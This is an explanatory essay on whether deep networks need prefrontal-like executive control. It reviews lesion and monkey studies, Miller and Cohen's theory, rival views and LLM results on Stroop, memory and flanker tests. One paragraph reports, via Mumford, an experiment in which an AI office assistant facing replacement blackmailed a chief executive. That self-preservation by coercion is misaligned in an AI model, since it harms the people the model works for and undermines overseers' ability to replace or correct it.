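# Prefrontal-like executive control in deep learning: the argument for it, the proposed mechanisms and the evidence

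## What the prefrontal cortex does and how a deep network differs

The prefrontal cortex (PFC) is the front part of the brain's frontal lobes. People and other primates need it for goal-directed behaviour that goes against habit. Psychologists call the abilities involved (holding a goal in mind, inhibiting habitual responses, switching rules, planning) executive function, or cognitive control. Deep neural networks, the learning systems behind most current AI, usually have no part designed for this job. Some researchers think this is one reason these networks fail on problems unlike those in their training data. Others think a network can learn the same control from training, without a dedicated part.

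### The prefrontal cortex and what its loss does

According to *An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function* (Miller and Cohen, 2001), the human PFC makes up over 30% of the cortex by mass. It has unusually broad connections, exchanging signals with almost every sensory system, with areas that prepare movement, and with deeper structures involved in memory, emotion and reward. It has no direct connection to the primary motor cortex, whose fibres run to the spinal cord, and its sensory input comes from later stages of processing. The two regions most relevant here are the dorsolateral PFC, on the upper outer side, and the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes.

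In the mid-twentieth century, many psychologists doubted that the prefrontal cortex did much for adult thinking, because adults with large frontal injuries often kept a normal IQ. The psychologist Brenda Milner changed that view in the 1960s (Kolb, 2022, *Brenda Milner*). Surgeons in Montreal were removing well-defined pieces of cortex from patients, often to treat epilepsy, and Milner could test the same people before and after the operation.

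Milner used the Wisconsin card sorting test. The examiner lays out four cards: one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. The patient takes cards from a deck of 128 and places each one under one of the four. A card can match by colour, shape or number. The examiner doesn't tell the patient which of these counts, only whether each placement is correct. After ten correct placements in a row, the examiner changes the rule without warning, and the patient has to drop the old rule and find the new one. The test ends when the patient has completed six rules or the deck runs out.

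Patients who lost dorsolateral frontal tissue completed an average of 3.3 rules before surgery and 1.4 after it, and their errors rose from 54.9 to 73.2. The number of rules completed barely changed in patients with orbitofrontal and temporal removals (5.3 before, 4.9 after) or with removals at the back of the brain (4.5 before, 4.6 after). The dorsolateral patients could usually find the first rule but could not abandon it once it no longer applied, which neuropsychologists call perseveration.

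Patients with prefrontal damage may persist with an old rule partly because negative feedback no longer moves them off it. In *Model-based lesion mapping of cognitive control using the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test*, Gläscher, Adolphs and Tranel (2019) fitted a computational model to the choices of 328 patients with brain lesions. The model has one weight each for colour, shape and number, and shifts the weights after every "right" or "wrong". Damage to the right PFC was associated with more perseverative errors and a smaller shift after "wrong". The sample contained more right-sided than left-sided lesions, but the result held in a subset of 239 patients with lesions spread evenly across the two sides.

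The other classic test is the Stroop test, introduced by John Ridley Stroop in 1935. A person sees colour words in coloured ink and has to name the ink while ignoring the word. If GREEN appears in red ink, the right answer is "red". Healthy people can do this but slow down, because reading is far more practised than naming colours and competes with it. Patients with frontal damage have more difficulty, especially when the instructions keep changing. Cipolotti, Mole and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive control & the anterior cingulate cortex*, studied 176 patients with focal brain injury and found that those with left frontal damage scored lower than those with right frontal damage or damage further back.

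Frontal patients show the same pattern outside these two tests: they can still perform the parts of a skill but have trouble coordinating them. Miller and Cohen cite a patient who, when making coffee, stirred first and then added the cream. Milner asked patients to write down as many words as they could beginning with a given letter. Patients with left frontal removals had an average IQ of 115 and normal recall of verbal material, but they scored 35.4, against 56.8 for right frontal patients. On a maze task, frontal patients broke the rules for correcting a mistake far more often than other patients did.

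The tests are imperfect markers, though. *Frontal Regions and Executive Function Testing* (Basso, Bosio and colleagues, 2025) compared patients with damage at the front of the brain, the back or both on 25 executive measures, and found no significant difference between the groups. The study had only 28 patients, with six in each of the two smaller groups, so it could easily have missed a real difference. *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex* (Chau, Law and colleagues, 2025) notes that patients with damage to the frontal pole, the foremost tip of the PFC, often pass the standard tests but still struggle in real life. A good score on card sorting is therefore weak evidence of intact executive function in a person or a machine.

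### Miller and Cohen's theory

Most proposals for a prefrontal component in a neural network derive, directly or indirectly, from the account Miller and Cohen published in 2001. In this account, many pathways in the brain compete to link what a person perceives to what the person does. By default, the strongest pathway, usually the most practised, determines the action. The prefrontal cortex holds a pattern of activity that represents the current goal and the means to reach it. This pattern sends extra excitation to the pathways that suit the goal, so that a weak but relevant pathway can determine the action instead of a strong but irrelevant one.

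Their example is crossing a street. Someone from a country where traffic drives on the right looks left by habit, which is the wrong way in England. Signs of being in England activate a prefrontal pattern that strengthens the pathway for looking right. If the pattern fades, the person "forgets" where they are and looks left again. After enough crossings, the pathway for looking right is strong enough to guide the person's behaviour without the PFC. Automatic and controlled behaviour differ by degree, according to how much support the correct pathway needs.

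In the Stroop task, the goal "name the ink" supports the colour pathway against the reading pathway, and a small network model of the task already worked this way. Miller and Cohen stress that the PFC modulates the processing between stimulus and response, while other parts of the brain carry it out. They compare the PFC to a railway switch operator, who sets the points but doesn't drive the trains. This influence is called top-down modulation, in which a goal signal strengthens or weakens processing elsewhere. On this account, inhibition needs no separate mechanism, because support for one pathway suppresses its rivals through local competition.

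A part with this job must hold its activity through distraction until the goal is met, yet change it promptly when the goal changes. It also needs access to many kinds of information and the ability to learn new goals. It must do all this without a further controller inside it, because the theory would then have to explain that controller too. Miller and Cohen suggested that the chemical messenger dopamine might let new content into the PFC at the right moments, an idea that engineers later adopted as gating.

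Much of the evidence comes from recordings of single neurons in monkeys. Asaad and colleagues taught monkeys to look left or right depending on which picture they had seen. The largest group of lateral prefrontal neurons, 44%, responded to a particular pairing of picture and direction, and relatively few responded to the picture or the movement alone. When the monkeys alternated between three rules with the same pictures and responses, the activity of over half the neurons depended on which rule applied. In another experiment, monkeys had to remember a picture while others went by. Prefrontal neurons, unlike those in the inferior temporal cortex, a visual area, kept up their activity for the remembered picture through the distractors.

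Recordings like these show that the information is present in the PFC, but not that other areas use it. The strongest evidence in Miller and Cohen's review that they do comes from an experiment by Tomita and colleagues, who cut the fibres joining the visual areas of the two hemispheres but left those joining the prefrontal areas intact. After a delay, neurons in the hemisphere that received no direct visual input from the cue still came to reflect the object the monkey had to recall. When they cut the prefrontal fibres too, this activity disappeared and the monkey performed worse.

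Miller and Cohen's theory left two large gaps. It did not explain how people can follow an almost unlimited range of instructions on first hearing (Miller and Cohen's example is "wink whenever I say bumblydoodle"), since the PFC can hardly store a pattern for each in advance. It also did not explain how a person updates a subgoal, such as the next chess move, while keeping the overall strategy in place.

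### One function or several

The abstract of *Prefrontal cortex* (2022), a short overview in *Current Biology*, calls the region "deeply divisive" on the question of what it does. The main dispute is whether executive function is a single ability. Friedman and Robbins (2021) review the evidence in *The role of prefrontal cortex in cognitive control and executive function* and conclude that it is partly one ability and partly several, a view the field calls unity and diversity.

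The behavioural side of that case relies on a method by Miyake and colleagues. They gave students nine tasks, three each for inhibiting a response, updating working memory (the small store of information in active use) and shifting between tasks. Scores on individual tasks correlated only weakly, at −0.05 to 0.34, but each score also depended on other skills, such as reading or colour vision. When the researchers used statistics to isolate what the three tasks for each ability had in common, the abilities correlated at 0.42 to 0.63, which indicates that they are related but distinct.

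Lesion studies give clearer evidence that executive control has distinct components. In marmosets, damage to the orbitofrontal cortex impairs the ability to reverse a choice when the rewarded object changes, while damage to the lateral PFC impairs the ability to shift from one dimension, such as shape, to another. Both abilities would look like flexibility to an observer. Brain imaging, however, shows that a common set of frontal and parietal areas is active across very different demanding tasks, which suggests a general-purpose system.

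Some researchers reject the idea of a controller. Cipolotti and colleagues argue that theories of cognitive control attribute powers close to those of a complete person to a piece of brain tissue, and must then explain what activates it. Many theories answer that the anterior cingulate cortex, an area on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, detects conflict between responses. But Cipolotti and colleagues found that Stroop performance did not depend on this area. Performance was linked to the left lateral frontal lobe, so their data support Miller and Cohen's central claim more than the wider theory built around it. Another view, which Friedman and Robbins also mention, is that control emerges from activity across the whole network and no particular area provides it. An engineer who wants to copy the PFC has to choose one of these views first, and neuroscience has not settled which is right.

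### What a deep network is

An artificial neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, and b is an adjustable constant. A deep network stacks many such layers, so the outputs of one become the inputs of the next.

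Training sets the weights by gradient descent. The network produces an answer to a training example, and a loss function L measures how wrong the answer is. An algorithm called backpropagation then works backwards through the layers and calculates, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

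new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

where η is the step size. Over millions or billions of examples the weights settle into values that do the task. No engineer writes the rules that the network ends up following.

After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and only the activity of the units changes from one input to the next. Miller and Cohen's paper makes a similar distinction, describing control through ongoing activity as faster than control through changed connections, just as throwing a railway switch is faster than laying new track. A network that had to retrain its weights whenever the sorting rule changed would do badly on the card test. To do well, it must carry the current rule in its activity, which requires some form of memory.

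Recurrence is one way to provide it. A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and feeds its own previous state back in:

hₜ = f(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ)

The state h at time t depends on the new input x and the previous state, and W and U are weight matrices. Everything the network remembers has to fit into h, and each new input disturbs it. The network therefore faces the same conflict between holding and updating information as the prefrontal cortex.

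The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, dispenses with the running state. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a list of numbers. At every layer a mechanism called self-attention mixes information between tokens. From each token the network computes a query, a key and a value, three lists of numbers that can be read loosely as what this token needs, what it offers for matching, and what it passes on. The review *Advancing bioinformatics with language models* gives the standard formula:

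Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and dₖ is the length of a key. In the sentence "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", the network compares the query of "it" with the key of each available token, and a close match gives a high score. If "trophy", "suitcase" and "fit" score 2, 1 and 0 after the division by √dₖ, and the other words are ignored, the softmax function turns these scores into positive weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which add up to one. The new representation of "it" is the weighted sum of the three values, so it carries mostly information from "trophy". A transformer runs many such comparisons in parallel in each layer. Its context window, the stretch of text that it can process at once, retains earlier tokens for later use, so Gros (2025), in *From generative AI to the brain*,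 sees an aspect of working memory in it.

### Two meanings of attention

Psychologists used the word "attention" long before engineers did, and they meant something different by it. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, defines attention as the flexible control of limited computational resources. In a typical experiment, a person stares at the centre of a screen while a cue indicates where a faint pattern will probably appear away from the centre. People detect the pattern better at the cued place, although their eyes have not moved, and visual neurons that respond to that place typically fire 20–30% more. Attention can be bottom-up, as when a single red shape stands out among black ones, or top-down, as when a person is told to look for a blue X. Part of the top-down signal comes from the PFC.

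Self-attention in a transformer has no scarce resource to ration in this sense. The network compares all the available tokens in parallel at every layer, whether or not they compete, and the only constraint is that the attention weights add up to one. It also has no separate goal signal, because the queries come from the same stream of tokens as the keys and values. Gros compares self-attention with bottom-up attention in the brain, and notes that neuroscientists usually study how a top-down attention signal affects sensory areas separately from how the brain produces that signal, whereas in a transformer the same training shapes both.

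A transformer could still have top-down control. An instruction at the start of a prompt is also a string of tokens, and every later token can draw on its values. The instruction could bias the processing of what follows, much as goal patterns do in Miller and Cohen's theory. Experiments are needed to test whether it does so reliably when a strong habit favors a different response. The use of the word "attention" in both fields is not evidence either way.

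### Terms for generalisation

The argument for adding executive parts to networks depends on how networks handle unfamiliar problems, and three terms recur in it. The first is inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Suppose that in the data, y is 1 when x is 1, 2 when x is 2 and 3 when x is 3. The rules y = x and y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) both fit, but for x = 4 the first gives 4 and the second gives 10. A learner that answers 4 is relying on a preference for straight lines that did not come from the data. In a network, such preferences come from the architecture and the training method.

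Out-of-distribution generalisation is good performance on inputs that differ systematically from the training data. For example, a network trained to add numbers of up to three digits generalises in this way if it can add six-digit numbers correctly, which is a much harder test than new three-digit sums.

Systematicity is the ability to apply a known rule to known elements in new combinations. Russin (2023), in *Compositionality and Cognitive Control in Neural Networks*, gives the example of someone who has just learned the invented verb "dax" and immediately understands "dax twice" without having met the phrase. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks lack the structure to explain this ability, and Marcus argued in 1998 that they can only interpolate between their training examples. Many researchers replied that such behaviour could emerge in a network without built-in symbols,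 and neither side clearly won the debate at the time. Russin suggests that the brain's mechanisms for cognitive control may act as an inductive bias towards systematicity, so that a network with similar mechanisms could learn to combine what it knows without hand-written rules.

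## The argument that deep learning lacks an executive component

In 2020 Jacob Russin, Randall O'Reilly and Yoshua Bengio argued for a prefrontal component in a short workshop paper, *Deep Learning Needs a Prefrontal Cortex*, which Russin later reprinted as a dissertation chapter. O'Reilly builds computer models of the brain, and Bengio is a pioneer of deep learning. The paper reviews other people's work and contains no experiment. It argues that deep networks of the time were weak at reasoning, systematicity, control in novel environments and abstract planning, all of which the prefrontal cortex supports in people. It concludes that the principles by which the prefrontal cortex works may supply an inductive bias that the networks lacked.

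### Four weaknesses of deep networks in 2020

The three authors use the researcher Léon Bottou's definition of reasoning: "algebraically manipulating previously acquired knowledge in order to answer a new question". A person who reasons picks a known operation, applies it, and feeds the result into the next operation, in whatever order the question requires. A deep network also chains operations, but its layers always run in the same order. By 2020 some networks had beaten people on datasets that require several steps of reasoning, but most still failed on questions outside their training distribution.

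Systematicity is closely related, because knowledge can be recombined only if it comes in reusable pieces. Experiments had shown that standard networks generalised poorly to combinations of known elements that were unlikely in the training data. No training set can cover all such combinations, since their number grows exponentially with length. For example, ten words give 100 two-word strings and a million six-word strings.

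The evidence on novel environments came largely from Atari video games. Researchers trained networks on these games by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. The networks became very good players, but small changes to a game's rules or screen layout could make them play much worse. People adapt to such changes far more easily.

The most successful reinforcement learning systems of the time were model-free, meaning that they learned which actions tend to lead to reward without predicting what each action would do. Model-based systems make such predictions with a world model, but most of them planned every time step separately, so the number of possible plans grew exponentially with the number of steps. With four possible actions at each step, there are 4²⁰ plans of twenty steps, or about a trillion. If the planner instead builds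 the plan from four ready-made routines of five steps each, there are only 4⁴ = 256. People seem to plan with routines like these, such as "get to the station".

Networks have improved at all of this since 2020, and a later section looks at how far training alone has taken them.

### The matching functions of the prefrontal cortex

Russin, O'Reilly and Bengio pair each weakness with findings about the PFC. Reasoning depends on working memory. For example, someone adding up a list of numbers has to remember the running total while reading the next number. Brain imaging studies have found prefrontal activity during deductive, inductive, relational and analogical reasoning.

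The main evidence for systematicity is an experiment by Wallis and colleagues in 2001. They trained monkeys to follow two rules, choosing either the picture that matched the one just shown or the one that didn't. Some prefrontal neurons responded according to which rule applied, regardless of which pictures the monkey was looking at. A rule stored in this form could in principle apply to pictures the monkey had never seen.

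The argument about novel environments rests on Miller and Cohen's theory that people need the prefrontal cortex (PFC) when a habit no longer fits the situation. A network that has played one Atari game for hundreds of hours resembles a person with an ingrained habit. On planning, "Deep Learning Needs a Prefrontal Cortex" cites studies that link the PFC to model-based learning, and others suggesting that the PFC represents actions on several timescales at once.

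### The principles an engineer might copy

The first principle is top-down modulation, in which one goal can change processing in many brain areas at once. Attention mechanisms in deep learning are similar, but the paper describes methods such as FiLM as a closer match because they let an input such as a question adjust every layer of a network. FiLM replaces a unit's activity h with γh + β, where the network computes γ and β from the question. A γ near zero suppresses h, and a large γ amplifies it.

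The second principle combines gating with serial processing. The PFC works with the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, to control what enters working memory and what stays there. The paper compares this to the gates in a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of recurrent network. Because working memory holds very little, the brain has to handle a long problem a few items at a time. A system that works in steps can combine the same operations in any order, and so solve problems for which it has no ready-made response.

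The third is learning from reward. Dopamine signals convey to the PFC how far a reward exceeded or fell short of expectation. Wang and colleagues proposed in 2018 that these signals slowly train the PFC's connections until its ongoing activity can itself carry out a learning procedure. An animal could then adapt quickly to a new situation without further changes to those connections.

These principles are supposed to improve generalisation by separating rules from the things the rules apply to. A computer program can sort any list because its instructions refer to places in memory, whatever those places contain. The PFC may act on the contents of other brain areas in a similar way. Russin argues in the dissertation that this would help because a network that has learned structure and content separately can handle a new combination by recognising a familiar structure and filling it with familiar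 content, without having to extrapolate.

The paper's text is more cautious than its title. The heading of the passage on a prefrontal module ends in a question mark, and the paper concludes only that these principles may inspire new architectures.

### System 1, System 2 and the Turing lecture

A year later Bengio reached a related diagnosis with Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, with whom he had shared the 2018 Turing Award. In their published lecture, *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021), they grant that larger networks with more data generally work much better, but hold that deep learning has fundamental deficiencies "that cannot be overcome by scaling alone". People learn new tasks from far fewer examples or trials than deep learning systems do, and adapt faster when conditions change. People can also solve problems through a deliberate sequence of steps, which deep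 learning had barely begun to do in 2021.

The lecture describes this last difference in the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms. System 1 tasks, such as recognising an object or understanding a simple sentence, feel effortless. System 2 tasks require a series of conscious steps. The distinction is close to Miller and Cohen's contrast between automatic and controlled behaviour, and in both accounts practice can make controlled behaviour automatic. In the lecture's example, a driver in a city with unusual traffic rules copes by recombining existing skills, and with practice the new combination stops needing attention. The lecture also suggests that System 1 could guide System 2 by guessing which lines of thought are worth following. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, worked somewhat like this. It used one of its networks to judge how promising a position was, so it did not have to search every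 continuation.

Like the 2020 paper, the lecture draws on neuroscience for inductive biases. The theories it cites, by Bernard Baars and by Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, are about consciousness. Its diagnosis is also broader, since a network's need for large amounts of data may have nothing to do with executive control.

Bengio developed the driving example in an interview, AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022). A North American who rents a car in London has to keep the changed traffic rule in mind and check each impulse against it. Bengio said that people are really good at this and that machine learning had nothing like it yet. The interviewer, the psychologist Stephen Hanson, doubted that people are very good at it. Bengio also thought that GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, lacked an "explicit attention-driven reasoning layer". But he rejected the idea that one part of the brain does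 System 1 and another does System 2. He found it more plausible that the brain's many parts communicate through a narrow channel, and that what we call explicit thought is whatever passes through it. His later architectures follow this view. The view fits poorly with the title of the 2020 paper, because it attributes control to the way ordinary parts are connected.

### Renewed calls in 2026

Ida Momennejad, a cognitive neuroscientist and computer scientist, has since argued on a Microsoft Research podcast for giving AI a "prefrontal cortex". Tian, Cai and colleagues (2026) go further in *Beyond Scaling*, announcing a "Prefrontal Turn". They compare a large language model to the back of the cortex, which stores knowledge and recognises patterns. They argue that more training will only enlarge that part, so engineers must build the executive layer separately, as software around the model that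 breaks down goals, manages memory and chooses tools.

Tian and colleagues rely mainly on a clinical comparison. Patients with prefrontal damage keep their language and knowledge but fail at plans with several steps, and they argue that language models do the same. However, some of these patients pass the standard tests, so the group is less uniform than the comparison suggests. Tian and colleagues also report that a model with 4 billion parameters performs comparably to one with 671 billion on structured tool use and information seeking. This is a good reason to doubt that performance depends only on size, but it doesn't show whether the small model succeeded because of a separate executive layer or better training. They also propose an artificial anterior cingulate cortex to detect conflicts and errors, although Cipolotti and colleagues found that Stroop performance did not depend on that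 area.

The mathematician David Mumford writes in *AIs and Humans with Agency* (2026) that language models "are missing the frontal brain lobe" because they answer requests and take no action of their own. He proposes one central language model with many "heads", each an agent that learns a particular job and does for the model what the frontal lobe does for a person. He doubts that deep learning is suited to forming plans, and expects training data to be a major obstacle. A game-playing system can practise against itself, but novels may be the closest thing to a simulator of office life.

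Mumford supports this with two experiments by the AI company Anthropic. In one, an AI system ran an office vending machine. An employee asked for a cube of tungsten as a joke, and the system ordered a whole supply, which didn't sell. In the other, an AI office assistant faced replacement and blackmailed the chief executive over an affair. Both systems behaved badly, but neither obviously failed to hold a goal or carry out steps. The first misjudged what people wanted, and the second was too persistent. These are better examples of missing social understanding than of a missing executive component.

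Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, cites the 2020 paper and treats the lack of prefrontal-like control as one possible cause of weak planning in AI models. He proposes training existing models partly on recordings of human brain activity, including activity from the PFC. He doubts that a new architecture would find much deeper regularities if it still learned from the same text. One can therefore accept that models lack executive control without wanting to add a new component. In June, Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, reported Stroop results that seemed to support the claim that models lack this control. The next section examines such tests.

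### Whether the conclusion follows

The premise about deep networks was fair for 2020, but the one about the PFC is weaker than it looks. Much of the evidence on reasoning comes from imaging, which can show that a region is active during a task but not that the task depends on it. Donoso also warns that inferring a mental process from an active region is not straightforward. Many demanding tasks activate frontal areas, so someone could probably have found a prefrontal study to match whatever networks did poorly in 2020.

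The labels that connect the two lists are also broad. "Inflexible" can describe both a patient who keeps sorting cards by colour after the rule changes and a network that fails when an Atari screen is altered, but the causes may differ. The patient can see the cards but can't abandon the old rule, whereas the network may not recognise the altered screen, in which case a better controller wouldn't help. To show that the two failures are alike, an experimenter would have to show that the network detects the change but still produces the old response.

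Even if both premises hold, they would show how people manage these tasks, and a machine might manage them differently. Russin grants in the dissertation that scale might compensate for something the brain has and a network lacks, and that computer programs already do long division better than people by methods quite unlike ours. Researchers have also often underestimated what ordinary networks can learn. In the 1980s, critics argued that a network could not properly learn the English past tense without explicit rules. By 2018, Kirov and Cotterell had trained networks with no built-in rules that correctly formed 98–99% of regular past tenses for verbs held out of training.

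That precedent has limits. Russin notes that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, trained on roughly a hundred human lifetimes of language. With so much data, it is hard to devise a test that is truly out of distribution, so a good score may reflect familiar examples rather than a general ability. He also points out that the missing inductive bias could come from something other than the architecture, such as the training objective or an environment to interact with.

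The largest gap in the argument is that a network could need executive functions without needing a dedicated part to perform them. Modulation, gating and serial processing could all be spread through the whole network, and an instruction in a prompt might serve as a goal signal. To show that a dedicated part helps, researchers would need to compare two networks of similar size, one with the part and one without, trained on the same data with equal care and tested on unfamiliar problems. An ablation could then show whether the part was responsible for any difference. The 2020 paper gives good reasons to run such experiments, but its argument alone can't establish that a dedicated part helps.

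### Episodic memory as the rival diagnosis

Some researchers think the most important thing deep learning lacks is episodic memory, the memory for particular events with their time and place. In the brain, it depends on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe. *Position: Episodic Memory is the Missing Piece for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2025) calls for adding it to agents built on language models. Park (2026) goes further and calls hippocampal memory the cornerstone of human-level AI.

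Park begins by distinguishing implicit from explicit memory. Implicit memory, which includes habits and skills, builds up slowly through repetition and error correction, and works automatically. Explicit memory, which covers events and facts, can form after a single experience. Language models also learn gradually by correcting errors, so Park classifies what they learn as implicit memory on an enormous scale.

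The proposed remedy is a separate memory with its own way of learning. It turns the current input E, a long list of numbers, into an index S that consists mostly of zeros. A matrix A records which entries of the index have been active together, and a second matrix P links each entry to its content. To recall something from a partial cue, the system computes:

S_cue = sparsify(E_cue)
S_full = σ(A · S_cue)
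Y = Pᵀ · S_full

Here σ keeps only the strongest entries, and Y is the recovered memory. For example, the word "summer" might bring back a beach, the sound of waves and the smell of the breeze. The system must be able to store a pattern after one exposure, mainly by strengthening links between entries that are active together. The errors that drive ordinary network training play at most a minor part in this storage.

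Park argues that the executive problem is partly a side effect of missing episodic memory. On this account, current models show little inhibition or task-switching because they don't need either without such memory. They already plan well within their context window. A model would have to filter out irrelevant tasks and return to old ones only when its work exceeded that window, as with a thousand-page book or a year-long project.

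This is plausible for long projects and less so for short ones. The Stroop test requires inhibition within seconds, and everything relevant to it fits easily into a context window. The two kinds of failure are also partly separate in people. Milner's orbitofrontal and temporal patients showed little impairment in card sorting, though the comparison is loose because a temporal removal need not destroy episodic memory. Park's description of recall also includes top-down attention from the PFC, so a hippocampal module would still need something to decide what to look for. In the AIhub interview, Bengio thought that GPT lacked both episodic memory and a layer for reasoning.

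The theory is hard to refute. Park counts a model's failure on a problem, after it has solved a closely related one, as a sign that explicit memory is missing, but a later model's success may be due to similar examples that its developers added to the training data. Park does propose a fair test, which is to train a model with no multiplication problems at all, teach it addition and the definition of multiplication, and see whether it can multiply. Success would be strong evidence of explicit memory. Park also concedes that language models already do things well beyond human implicit memory, and attributes this to their scale and more powerful training method. But if scale can extend implicit learning that far, its limits are unclear.

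Researchers also disagree about which part of the brain a language model resembles. Tian and colleagues, like Mumford, compare it to the back of the cortex. Park considers it closer to the basal ganglia, which store habits, but in the 2020 paper the basal ganglia are part of the control system that networks lack. Because the analogy allows all of these matches, it is of little help in identifying what networks are missing.

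### The objection to brain analogies

A more general objection is that AI doesn't need to resemble the brain. The neuroscientist Dean Buonomano argues this in The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*. The transformer was a turning point for AI, and it is very unlike a brain. It has no recurrent connections, no sense of time and, in Buonomano's view, no working memory of its own. As it writes, it adds each new piece of text to its input and reads the whole again, so the growing text serves as its working memory. If that is right, engineers have already reproduced a central prefrontal function by a method that isn't based on the PFC. Buonomano also doubts that the gates of an LSTM have a close biological counterpart, whereas Russin, O'Reilly and Bengio use those gates to describe how the PFC works.

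People who raise this objection usually say that engineers don't study birds to build better planes. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which argues for brain-inspired AI, responds that the pioneers of aviation did study birds, and some engineers still do. It adds that planes don't need to fly as well as birds in every respect, while a major goal of AI is to equal human intelligence. The second answer is better, but it concerns what a machine should be able to do, and a machine could match human planning without planning the way humans do.

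Anthony Zador, another neuroscientist, gives a more practical reason in The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks*. He argues that the brain is a good place to look for solutions because evolution has had 500 million years of trial and error. At the time, he counted planning over several timescales among the things AI did poorly. His lesson about balancing competing goals comes closest to executive function, though he admits that nobody fully understands how animals do it.

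Accounts of AI's history disagree about how much looking to the brain has helped. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) credits neuroscience with much of deep learning's progress. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, finds that the brain inspired AI researchers only loosely and that ideas mostly travelled from AI to neuroscience.

Others accept the brain as a model but disagree about how closely to copy it. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) describes one camp that would borrow only high-level functions such as reasoning, because it considers the brain's details needlessly complex. The neuroscientist Randal Koene replies that working out such functions from the outside is like reverse-engineering a computer chip by watching five hand-picked programs run on it. His objection also applies to the proposal for an artificial PFC, because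 an engineer who knows that the part should hold the goal and suppress the habit still has to invent most of the mechanism.

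## How language models perform on tests of executive function

If language models lack executive control, they should do badly on the tests that psychologists use to look for prefrontal damage. Researchers have given them many of these tests, and three of the studies seem to contradict each other. In one, models failed the Stroop test once the lists of words grew long. In another, models remembered more than people do but were worse at ignoring distractions and switching rules. In the third, models sorted cards about as well as people, though two of the three models had failed the Stroop test in the first study.

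### The Stroop test with long lists

In *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (2025; final version in PNAS Nexus, June 2026), Patel, Wang and Fan tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model received an image of one to forty words and had to read the words or name their colours. Dolan lists five kinds of material: colour words in matching colours, colour words in conflicting colours, a mixture of the two, neutral office words, and strings of the letter X.

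In a Stroop test using colour words printed in conflicting colours, GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly with five words. Its score fell to 57% with ten words, 22% with twenty and 15% with forty, according to TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 76% with twenty words but 24% with forty. People stay at around 95% even in tests that last up to an hour. The models read words almost perfectly and remained excellent at naming colours that matched the word, according to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, though heise's *Stroop effect* reports a drop in accuracy on matching words when there were forty.

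The models got almost none of the conflicting words right on mixed lists, according to the PNAS Nexus press release *AI fails classic attention test*. Dolan's scores for forty conflicting words, 1% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude, are lower than those in the other reports and probably come from the mixed lists.

The models named the colours of the X strings almost perfectly. As with words, this required them to find the items in the image, tell the colours apart and write the answers in order, so neither poor colour vision nor the length of the answer can explain the collapse by itself. The mixed lists also suggest that the models were reading the words and not just guessing. With five colours, for example, guessing would score about 20%, but reading every conflicting word would score zero.

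Patel told Dolan that the cause is the lack of an explicit mechanism for top-down modulation. He thinks transformer attention can only put a soft constraint on reading, whereas an executive mechanism would impose a hard one. This doesn't fit very well with Miller and Cohen's theory, in which the PFC also only biases a competition between pathways and inhibition needs no mechanism of its own. If they are right, the brain's constraint is soft too, and would have to differ from the transformer's in strength or duration.

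The press release also shows a conversation from January 2025 in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given an image of ten words and no instructions. It recognised the Stroop test but named only seven of the ten colours correctly. Patel and colleagues take this as evidence that recognising the task isn't enough to perform it. But nobody had told the model to name the colours, so the example is weak evidence that it failed to hold a goal.

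The paper's main results were old when it came out, because an abstract that accompanied the *Supplementary Materials* (2025) had reported them in January 2025. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues ran a smaller test on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. TechRadar quotes the paper as finding only "slight" improvements, and the press release calls the results similar, but neither gives a score for each model. The exception was GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode, which could write and run a program to do the test and made no mistakes when it did.

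### Strong memory and weak control

De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) tested smaller models on a wider range of executive functions in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*. They used two sizes each of Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2. These six models have 7 to 72 billion parameters and are open-weight, so anyone can download them. The researchers wrote thirty variants of the prompts because small changes to a prompt can change a model's score.

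The models did very well on memory. All six could repeat fifty digits almost without error, while people manage about seven. In the operation span test, which requires checking sums while remembering numbers, the models scored 92–99%, against roughly 53% for people. They did less well when they had to rearrange what they remembered. The best model could repeat fifteen digits backwards 83% of the time and the worst never could, though people usually manage only about five digits. On the n-back test, which asks whether the current item matches the one n steps earlier, the models were roughly level with people.

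This comparison favours the models, because the digits stay in the context window while they answer. A person hears or sees each digit once and then has to remember it. For the forward test, a fairer comparison would be with a person copying the digits from a sheet of paper.

To test inhibition, de Langis and colleagues used the flanker task, in which the model must respond only to the middle letter of a string such as BBCBB. X and C call for one answer and B and V for the other, so the outer letters in this string point to the wrong answer. The models got 40–60% of such strings right, about what guessing between two answers would give, while people got 93–96% right.

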